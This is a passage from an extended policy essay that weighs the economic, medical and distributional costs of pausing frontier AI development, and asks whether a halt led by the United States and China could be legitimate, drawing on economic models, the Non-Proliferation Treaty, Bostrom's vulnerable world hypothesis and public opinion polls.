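Progress in other fields still matters on the impersonal view. If Trammell and Aschenbrenner are right that speeding up all technology together usually makes survival more likely, a halt that slowed every field could lower the chance of survival. A halt that covered only general-purpose AI could lower it much less, or raise it.

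Some contributors to online forums dispute the case for delay by arguing that a misaligned superintelligence would not leave the universe empty. It might kill everyone and then build a huge civilisation of its own, and if the minds in it had good lives, much of the value that Bostrom feared losing would remain. This argument depends on whether such minds would be conscious and what they would want, which nobody knows. Even a favourable answer would not console people who care about human survival for its own sake.

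Others say it is wrong to give billions of living people almost no weight because of speculation about the next million years. They add that few people act as if they accept the impersonal view, since birth rates are falling and voters mostly care about the present. Supporters of delay reply that governments plan decades ahead for climate change and centuries ahead for nuclear waste. Bostrom thinks governments come closer to serving their present citizens than all possible future people. That may be true, but it doesn't show that governments are right to do so.

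Both views can favour a pause of a few years. They differ most over long delays, which the person-affecting view rejects unless the danger is very high and research is slow but useful.

### Growth against extinction

"The A.I. Dilemma" (2024), by the economist Charles Jones, examines a different cost, lost economic growth. As Bostrom describes the model, a planner decides how long to run an AI that raises growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. When the planner switches it off, the danger ends and people keep the wealth they have gained.

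A simple version shows what the answer depends on. Let g be the extra growth from AI each year and δ the yearly risk of extinction. Let V be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Running the AI for another year makes people richer by a fraction g but puts a fraction δ of everything they value at risk. It is worth continuing as long as

V < g/δ.

With growth of 10 per cent and a risk of 1 per cent, the planner stops when V, the value of a year of life relative to a year's consumption, reaches 10. V rises as people get richer, at a rate that depends on γ, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption declines. If V is 6 today, the planner continues for now.

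| γ | Best time to run the AI | How much richer people become | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times | 33% |
| 1.5 | 8.1 years | 2.3 times | 7.8% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.6 times | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.3 times | 2.4% |

Economists consider all of these values of γ reasonable, yet the tolerable risk ranges from about 2 to 33 per cent. If the yearly risk were 2 per cent instead of 1, V would exceed g/δ and the planner would never switch the AI on.

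Wealth alone is therefore a weak reason to accept a risk of extinction, especially for people who are already comfortable, but longer lives are a much stronger one. Bostrom notes that the tolerable risk rises greatly once the AI in Jones's model also reduces deaths from other causes, because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra purchases do. So someone who opposes a pause because of what existing people would lose should base the argument mainly on AI's medical benefits.

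The model suits dangers that last as long as people use AI, such as the misuse of powerful systems. It suits superintelligence less well, because much of its risk may come when it is first launched, and it might be impossible to switch off afterwards.

### What the proposed halts would cost sooner

Most proposals would let people keep using existing models, though hospitals, programmers and businesses would lose the improvements they had expected. If the economy takes decades to adopt new methods, as *AI as Normal Technology* predicts, companies could keep finding uses for existing models throughout a short pause.

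Investors would lose more, because they have paid for chips and buildings in the hope of better models. An H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025. At that price, the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counts would have cost roughly $630 billion. This estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, because chip prices vary and it leaves out buildings and power supplies.

A halt on training would waste only part of that money, since owners could use many of the chips to run existing models. If a fifth of the chips had no permitted use, owners would have spent about $126 billion on idle hardware. A complete shutdown would idle all the chips. Chips also go out of date quickly. If a chip is useful for five years, a two-year shutdown would waste up to two-fifths of its working life, and a ban of several decades would waste all the life it had left.

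The damage could spread beyond the owners if they had borrowed heavily or if share prices depended on future models. Bostrom lists a recession among the ways a pause could backfire, and fears that people who no longer expected growth would fight harder over what already existed. He also warns that badly written rules could burden useful applications without reducing the real danger.

Slower research is harder to price. Suppose new AI would make medical research s times faster, and a pause of L years keeps research at its present pace. A discovery that is still far off then arrives late by

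L × (1 − 1/s) years.

If new AI would double the pace of medical research, a two-year pause would delay the discovery of a new treatment by one year. If it would raise the pace by only a tenth, the delay would be about two months. A treatment that prevented 1 per cent of all deaths would save about 620,000 lives a year, so these delays would result in about 620,000 and 110,000 preventable deaths, respectively. Exempting medical AI from the halt would reduce this loss of life.

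The losses from a halt would be large, but a small reduction in the risk of extinction can outweigh them. Lowering that risk by one percentage point would save about 82 million lives in expectation, counting only people now alive.

### Two years or several decades

People who describe what would be lost in a halt often have a permanent ban in mind, while supporters may be asking for a two-year halt. In the table below, launching now carries a 20 per cent risk, and success would give existing people very long lives. The background hazard is 0.1 per cent a year.

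| | Two-year pause | Thirty-year ban |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive who die before it ends | About 1.5% | Between a fifth and a half |
| Longest delay to a discovery, if new AI would double the pace of research | 1 year | 15 years |
| Chance that another existential catastrophe comes first | 0.2% | 3% |
| Launch risk needed for existing people to gain | Below 18.8% | Not even zero is enough |
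| Launch risk needed for humanity's survival to become more likely | Below 19.8% | Below 17.6% |

The low estimate of deaths over thirty years uses today's death rate, and the high estimate uses Bostrom's constant rate of 2.5 per cent. Even at the lower rate, existing people as a group would lose more from the ban than they could gain from perfect safety. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival would accept the ban in return for a reduction in extinction risk of less than three percentage points.

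On either view, the two-year pause would be justified if safety research cut the risk by just 1.2 percentage points. McAleese's guess of one point a year would give two points over the pause. The table is also based on the assumptions that superintelligence is ready to launch and would end most deaths immediately. If it is still ten years away, or if new treatments need long trials, a pause would harm existing people less than these figures suggest.

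### Who would lose most

A two-year pause would barely change a healthy 20-year-old's chance of living to see superintelligence. An 85-year-old has roughly a one in ten chance of dying each year, so nearly a fifth of people that age would die during the pause. If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, Bostrom's rule implies that an 85-year-old who thinks only of personal survival should accept a launch risk of nearly 50 per cent, while the 20-year-old should wait until the risk falls to a few per cent.

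Old people often care about their grandchildren, who are young enough to wait. Bostrom accepts this but points out that younger people also care about their parents and grandparents, and he thinks the two effects may roughly cancel out.

Giving extra weight to the people who are worst off generally favours an earlier launch, because the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. The main exception is the view that a person who reaches about seventy has had a full life and gains little from more years. This view would give the young more weight and lengthen the best delay. Bostrom rejects it, partly because a study of hospital patients over eighty found that more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

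The conflict between age groups could also prolong a halt. Bostrom warns that if the people in charge are always healthy and middle-aged, they may always prefer to wait a little longer. By the time they are old, a younger group has taken over and has its own reasons for delay.

People in poorer countries have more to gain from better medicine and cheaper goods. Bostrom finds that their average remaining life expectancy is lower than in rich countries, even though their populations are younger. His argument that they should prefer an earlier launch depends on their getting a reasonable share of the benefits, but he largely sets aside how those benefits would be distributed. A country with no AI industry bears the full risk of extinction but can't count on an equal share of the profits. It would lose less from a halt if its people could keep using good existing models, including those that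 anyone can download.

The financial losses would fall on far fewer people. Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and the three makers of specialised memory sell most of what large training runs require, and Taiwan's economy would be particularly exposed. AI companies would lose the growth their investors expect, but those with the best permitted models might lose less than newcomers because competitors couldn't release better ones. Tens of thousands of researchers would have to change what they work on. These groups are small, organised and rich enough to lobby, whereas patients don't know which of them might have benefited from a future cure.

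Governments could compensate hardware owners fairly easily. MIRI's plan relies partly on paying people to hand over chips. At $31,000 each, the million or so chips that investigators might fail to trace would cost about $31 billion. Buying every frontier chip would cost about half a per cent of one year's world output. Governments could also pay AI researchers to work on safety, which would help keep the risk falling during the halt.

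The Montreal Protocol is a useful precedent for helping poorer countries. Richer members set up a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of giving up CFCs, which made it easier for those countries to join. An AI agreement could similarly pay for computing power and access to permitted models in countries that have little of either.

Nobody can compensate people who die during a halt. The closest alternative would be to spend much more on medical trials and ageing research, using whatever AI the halt allows. If that research succeeded, it would help the people with most to lose from a delay and, by Bostrom's calculation, make a longer pause worthwhile.

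## Who could legitimately impose a halt

Compensation would make a halt fairer to the people who lose from it, but paying for a loss does not by itself give anyone the right to impose it. The MIRI draft would put the United States and China in charge of a halt, perhaps with another power or two joining later. Those two countries have about a fifth of the world's people, and their rules would bind everyone else, including countries that had not signed.

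### Consent, procedure and results

Political philosophers disagree about what gives an authority the right to rule. Some hold that the people it governs must have agreed to it. Others care more about how it makes decisions, and ask whether it hears the people affected, applies the same rules to everyone and lets someone independent correct its mistakes. Still others judge it by results. Joseph Raz, for example, held that an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people act on the reasons they already have more reliably than they would by using their own judgement.

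A halt led by two powers is weakest on consent. Governments that signed would have legally agreed, but a country without its own chip industry could hardly refuse, because members would not sell chips to countries outside the agreement. A government's signature is also weak evidence that its people agree.

The MIRI draft does little better on procedure. Each member of its Executive Council would have a veto, while countries outside the council would have no vote on its decisions. Giving every country a vote would be fairer to governments, though not obviously to people, since India and Tuvalu would count equally. It would also be slow. The London institute Chatham House warns that the UN's search for consensus could weaken AI rules until every country accepts them.

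The best argument for a two-power halt is its results. If it prevented human extinction, Nigerians would benefit as much as Americans. But experts disagree widely about that risk, and a government that thought the risk tiny would see mostly losses from a halt. A fair procedure can give people a reason to comply with a decision they think mistaken, as losing voters do after an election. Results alone might justify a short emergency halt, but the longer it lasts, the less excuse the two powers have for not bringing in everyone else.

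### The non-proliferation bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best-known attempt to restrain a technology that some countries already have. It defines the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. All other members agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. In return, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

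Many countries think the five have not kept their promise. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. India rejected the original bargain from the start, and in 1998 Jaswant Singh, who became foreign minister later that year, called it "nuclear apartheid".

An AI halt would be more equal than the nuclear treaty in one way. The MIRI draft would forbid the United States and China, like everyone else, to train models above the limit, and their companies would have the most work to stop. But the two leaders would keep their best existing models, most of the chips and most of the people who know how to use them. If governments later approved a joint project to build superintelligence, the same two countries would probably run it. Other countries would then have given up their own chance at the technology only to see the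 leaders get it. Negotiators could reduce this grievance by making the leaders' duties as specific as everyone else's, unlike the disarmament promise in the nuclear treaty, which has no deadline.

Governments outside the United States, China and Europe have mostly asked for more AI. In 2024 more than 140 countries co-sponsored a Chinese-led UN resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. According to Chatham House, many countries in the Global South put access to computing power and training data ahead of making their own rules, and middle powers are wary of strict governance because they fear losing access. Husan Chahal of the National Bureau of Asian Research, whom Cave quotes in *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds*, says that many Asian governments treat AI first as a tool for economic development, though they may still worry about catastrophic risks.

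These accounts come from outsiders, and a government can want access to AI while also wanting nobody to build superintelligence. Nearly 100 countries sought binding rules on autonomous weapons in November. They cannot all have been European, so many governments elsewhere evidently accept some limits. A country with no frontier developer might even gain from a halt that guaranteed it access to good existing models, because it would stop falling further behind.

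### Bostrom's vulnerable world

People who oppose a halt to protect liberty worry less about its unfairness than about what its enforcers might become. Much of this debate goes back to Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one through luck rather than wisdom.

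His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will eventually gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from committing crimes that nearly everyone opposes, and no authority can reliably make countries cooperate when their vital security is at stake. Human motives also vary so much that a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

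| Type of vulnerability | How devastation comes about | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Small groups can easily cause mass destruction | A nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery |
| Type 2a | Powerful actors have strong reasons to do something devastating | A nuclear first strike that leaves the enemy unable to reply |
| Type 2b | Many people each do slight damage, and it adds up | Global warming several times worse than the real one |
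| Type 0 | Developers overlook a hidden danger and have bad luck | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

Bostrom turns to policing and global governance because he finds the alternatives inadequate. In his view, stopping all invention would be a catastrophe in itself. Secrets leak, or somebody else rediscovers them, and threats do not deter people who are willing to die. He also expects little from persuasion, suggesting that halving the number of people with apocalyptic motives might cut Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, since one such person could be enough.

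To protect against a Type 1 technology, states would have to watch people closely enough to stop an attack while it was being prepared. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones, AI checks the recordings, and officers respond to anything suspicious. He calculates that this would cost $140 a person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. With a Type 2a technology, the states themselves would be the danger, which policing would not solve, so he considers much stronger global governance.

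He says that he has left out most of the arguments against both. The journalist Kelsey Piper objected that universal surveillance would not stop governments from enforcing laws selectively or criminalising legitimate behaviour. The economist Robin Hanson worried that stronger global governance could create a single point of failure. A halt would carry the same risk, because a faction that gained control of the body enforcing it could exempt its own AI projects while shutting down everyone else's.

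The race to build superintelligence is mostly a Type 2a problem at present. In a close parallel that Bostrom describes, the physicists of the Manhattan Project find a 1 per cent chance that their bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and need ten more years to be sure. The project's leaders would want to wait, but might go ahead for fear that Hitler would not wait. The remedy is an agreement between governments, with inspections of a few very large projects, and it does not require anyone to wear a surveillance collar. Superintelligence would become a Type 1 problem only if small groups could build it.

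### How far the watching would spread

Under the MIRI draft, a person could own AI chips worth half a million dollars without declaring them, but some parts of a halt would intrude much further into people's lives.

| What inspectors would watch | People directly affected |
|---|---|
| Chip factories and large sales | A few companies and their customers |
| Large data centres | Their owners and staff |
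| AI research | Tens of thousands of researchers |
| What people ask permitted models | Hundreds of millions of users |
| Home computers | Nearly everyone |

Supporters of a halt point out that the world already controls nuclear material without a global tyranny. The International Atomic Energy Agency has only a few hundred inspectors, who visit sites in most countries, and hardly anyone else notices them. This is a good reply to the fear that a halt would require tyranny, as long as the inspectors enforcing it watch only factories and data centres.

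It is much weaker for the lower rows. A nuclear bomb will always need uranium or plutonium, but dangerous AI needs less hardware as methods improve, so inspectors would have to keep moving down the table to maintain the same level of safety. Even at the start, the MIRI draft would restrict research. A law against developing better algorithms limits what scientists can publish and discuss, and a repressive government could use it as an excuse to jail professors it considers troublesome.

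A treaty could bar inspectors from home computers. But a government that believed somebody could train a lethal AI in a bedroom would have a strong reason to break that rule. Anyone who fears this should prefer a pause to a permanent ban, because a pause could end before inspectors began monitoring people as well as buildings.

Continued AI development, like a halt, could lead to tyranny. Bostrom's panopticon depends on AI to interpret billions of recordings, and a government with superintelligence could watch its citizens far more thoroughly than inspectors counting chips would. Anyone who opposes a halt on grounds of liberty therefore has to show that its enforcers would be more dangerous than whoever won the race to superintelligence.

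### Imposing risk without consent

Building superintelligence also imposes a choice on people who never agreed to it. In 2023, Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* objected that "a handful of CEOs" had decided for everyone that AGI should exist. The researcher Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", as Common Dreams reports in *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. Häggström's call for majority consent is based on the same objection.

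A rule against endangering anyone without their permission would forbid driving. Societies allow driving because the risk to each pedestrian is small, nearly everyone benefits from roads, and the law compensates victims. Superintelligence might also benefit nearly everyone, but the risk to each person is small only if extinction is very unlikely, and an extinction would leave nobody to compensate.

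As a rough guide to what counts as small, Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggests that even a risk imposed for society's wider benefit should not normally exceed a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year for any member of the public. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. That is about 1 per cent a year, or 100 times the British limit. Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 over a century is about ten times the limit. The estimates of the most sceptical forecasters in the 2022 tournament fall well below it.

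Defenders of AI development can reply that a halt would also lead to deaths without consent, since some people would die of diseases that superintelligence might have cured. But a failed launch of superintelligence would kill people who would otherwise have lived, whereas a halt would leave people with illnesses they already had, and many moral traditions consider killing worse than failing to save. A later generation could also reverse a halt, but not an extinction. These differences make restraint the better default while people decide. They do not entitle a few governments to decide for everyone, and a dying patient could reasonably find them unconvincing.

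### What people say they want

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. Hendrix's *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* compares five national polls from 2026, in which between 55 and 77 per cent said this or wanted AI to slow down. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in September, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent about right and 8 per cent too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* describes a poll of 2,051 adults in the same month, in which very few wanted to stop AI completely. Most thought the country needed AI to compete, and many hoped it would lead to medical discoveries.

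Support for a halt depends heavily on the alternative offered. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a survey in which voters chose between pairs of policies, usually after seeing the main objection to each. A ban on AI more powerful than today's, lasting until research proved it safe, easily beat no regulation but lost just as clearly to mandatory safety standards. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* and the poll in Common Dreams both found about two-thirds in favour of a pause, but neither result shows whether respondents would have preferred standards.

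The most useful figures from outside the United States come from a September 2026 poll by the research firm Public First for Politico. The Romanian broadcaster Digi24 reports the poll in *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the American results. The poll asked people in six countries whether AI was already good enough, so development should pause to reduce the risks, or whether development should continue because the benefits are significant.

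| Poll | Sample | Choice | Result | Cost mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | 1,509 US adults | Favour or oppose a temporary pause on AI that outperforms people at most tasks, until there are stronger regulations | 67% favour, 16% oppose | None |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely US voters | Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation | Main objections |
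| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same voters | Temporary ban or mandatory standards | 21% ban, 66% standards | Main objections |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | More than 1,300 likely US voters | Support or oppose pausing advanced AI and permanently banning superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose | Not reported |
| Public First, September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | Pause or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue | Loss of significant benefits |
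| Public First, September 2026 | Over 2,000 adults in each of six countries, including the US | Pause or continue | 45–51% pause, 30–40% continue | Loss of significant benefits |

Support in the United States was 67 per cent when people heard of no drawbacks and 48 per cent when they heard about lost benefits. The polls were a year apart and differed in other ways, so the mention of lost benefits may not explain the whole gap. Pollsters also commonly ask people to weigh safety against competition. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 Americans, which The Straits Times describes in *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 73 per cent put safe development ahead of staying ahead of other countries, and 23 per cent chose the reverse. In the Public First poll, 53 per cent of Canadians and Britons would accept falling behind for the sake of safety, while nearly half of Trump's voters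 would rather stay ahead even if it meant taking risks.

None of these results shows how people would feel about a halt that delayed a cure for cancer, brought in foreign inspectors or led to air strikes. People also don't seem to feel strongly about the issue. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain reports that 27 per cent of 3,008 American voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A government that relied on public support for a halt might lose it once the drawbacks became visible.

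All six countries in the Politico poll are rich and Western, and people elsewhere are much more hopeful about AI. In a Gallup survey that Cave describes, more than 90 per cent of people in China and Vietnam said AI would mostly improve daily life, compared with 36 per cent in the United States. Zhang and Johnson report in *AI becomes a top global concern* that another Public First survey, of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, found the most optimism in Nigeria, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil.

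Some of this optimism may come from knowing less about AI. Hindustan Times' *Is AI a 'first world problem' right now?* notes that India ranked 34th of 37 countries in the share of people who had heard or read a lot about AI, and that concern in the United States rose along with awareness. But Gallup found that the heaviest users were the least anxious in almost every country. People who are hopeful about AI may also want rules for it. In April 2025 AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, surveyed 6,961 people in six countries, including Brazil, South Africa and Japan, and concluded that they did not want AI regulation weakened.

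Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), a study of 25 countries, found that more people trusted their own country and the European Union to regulate AI than trusted the United States or China. This weakens the case for a halt imposed by those two powers, because the countries best able to enforce it are not the ones most people would choose to run it. American voters are also divided over working with other countries. In a Fox News poll of 1,002 voters in May 2026, six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate internationally, while six in ten Republicans wanted to act independently.

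The polls are decent evidence that many people in rich Western countries would consent to a temporary pause. They are much weaker evidence of consent to a permanent ban, and almost no evidence of consent to two governments binding everyone else.

### Force against a country that never signed

A treaty binds only the countries that join it, so a country outside the agreement could build a large data centre and refuse to let inspectors in without breaking any promise. The UN Charter forbids other states from attacking that country except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation, and a training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense.

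Acting through the Security Council would be fairer than unilateral force. Every UN member has agreed to carry out the council's decisions, so it can bind a country that never signed a particular treaty. In 2004, for example, it required all states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto any decision, so the council would never authorise force against one of them. The MIRI draft provides for review after an attack, which is a much weaker check than requiring the council's approval beforehand.

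Past attacks on nuclear sites are a poor precedent for striking a country that stayed out of an AI halt. Iraq in 1981 and Iran in 2025 both belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty when foreign aircraft bombed their facilities, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the 1981 attack. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside the treaty, and nobody bombed their plants to stop them.

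Supporters of force can also argue from consent. A training run that could kill everyone endangers people in other countries who never agreed to the risk. Health officials may quarantine an infectious traveller who never agreed to the rule. The argument is serious, but it relies on the attacker's own estimate of the danger, and a government will be tempted to exaggerate the danger of a rival's project. Even a small chance of extinction can seem to justify almost any war. Around 1950, some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could build a large nuclear arsenal. Their government refused, and the catastrophe they feared has not happened.

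Force against a non-member would be defensible only if the country had received a fair offer to join, independent experts had examined the evidence, milder measures had failed, and the attack did not risk a larger war. These conditions might allow force against a small country secretly training a very dangerous model, but almost certainly not against a nuclear-armed country.

### Safeguards

Several safeguards could make a halt more legitimate, and each answers a different complaint.

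| Safeguard | Objection it answers | What it leaves unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry after a few years unless members renew it | The halt and its surveillance could become permanent | Leaders may control the renewal |
| Access to permitted models, computing power and later benefits | Poorer countries give up more than they receive | Access depends on the leaders keeping their word |
| Equal inspection of all members, with published findings | Leaders could cheat or invent accusations | Some evidence must stay secret |
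| Appeal to independent judges | Enforcers could punish rivals or innocent people | Judges may be too slow in an emergency |
| Votes for countries outside the leading group | Two powers decide for everyone | Decisions take longer, and more countries can block them |

An expiry date protects weaker countries only if they have a say in renewal. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally had a 25-year term. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, and countries without nuclear weapons lost the chance to make further renewals depend on progress towards disarmament. Finke's five-year term for an AI halt would give weaker countries bargaining power at each renewal, provided the leading powers could not renew it alone.

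Equal inspection would correct another weakness of the nuclear treaty, under which the five nuclear-weapon states choose which civilian sites to open to inspectors, while other members must accept inspection of all their nuclear material. It would be difficult to negotiate because, according to Chatham House, China cannot accept outside access to confidential models and training methods. Inspectors might begin by counting chips and measuring electricity use, which would reveal much less confidential information.

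People as well as governments should be able to appeal, including researchers whom officials have barred from working and owners whose chips they have seized. In urgent cases, the treaty could let officials act at once, but their order would lapse unless judges confirmed it within a few weeks. Chatham House thinks that lasting AI governance may emerge only in response to a crisis. Frightened governments would then write the rules in a hurry, so anyone who wants the treaty to include expiry dates and courts of appeal would do well to draft those provisions beforehand.
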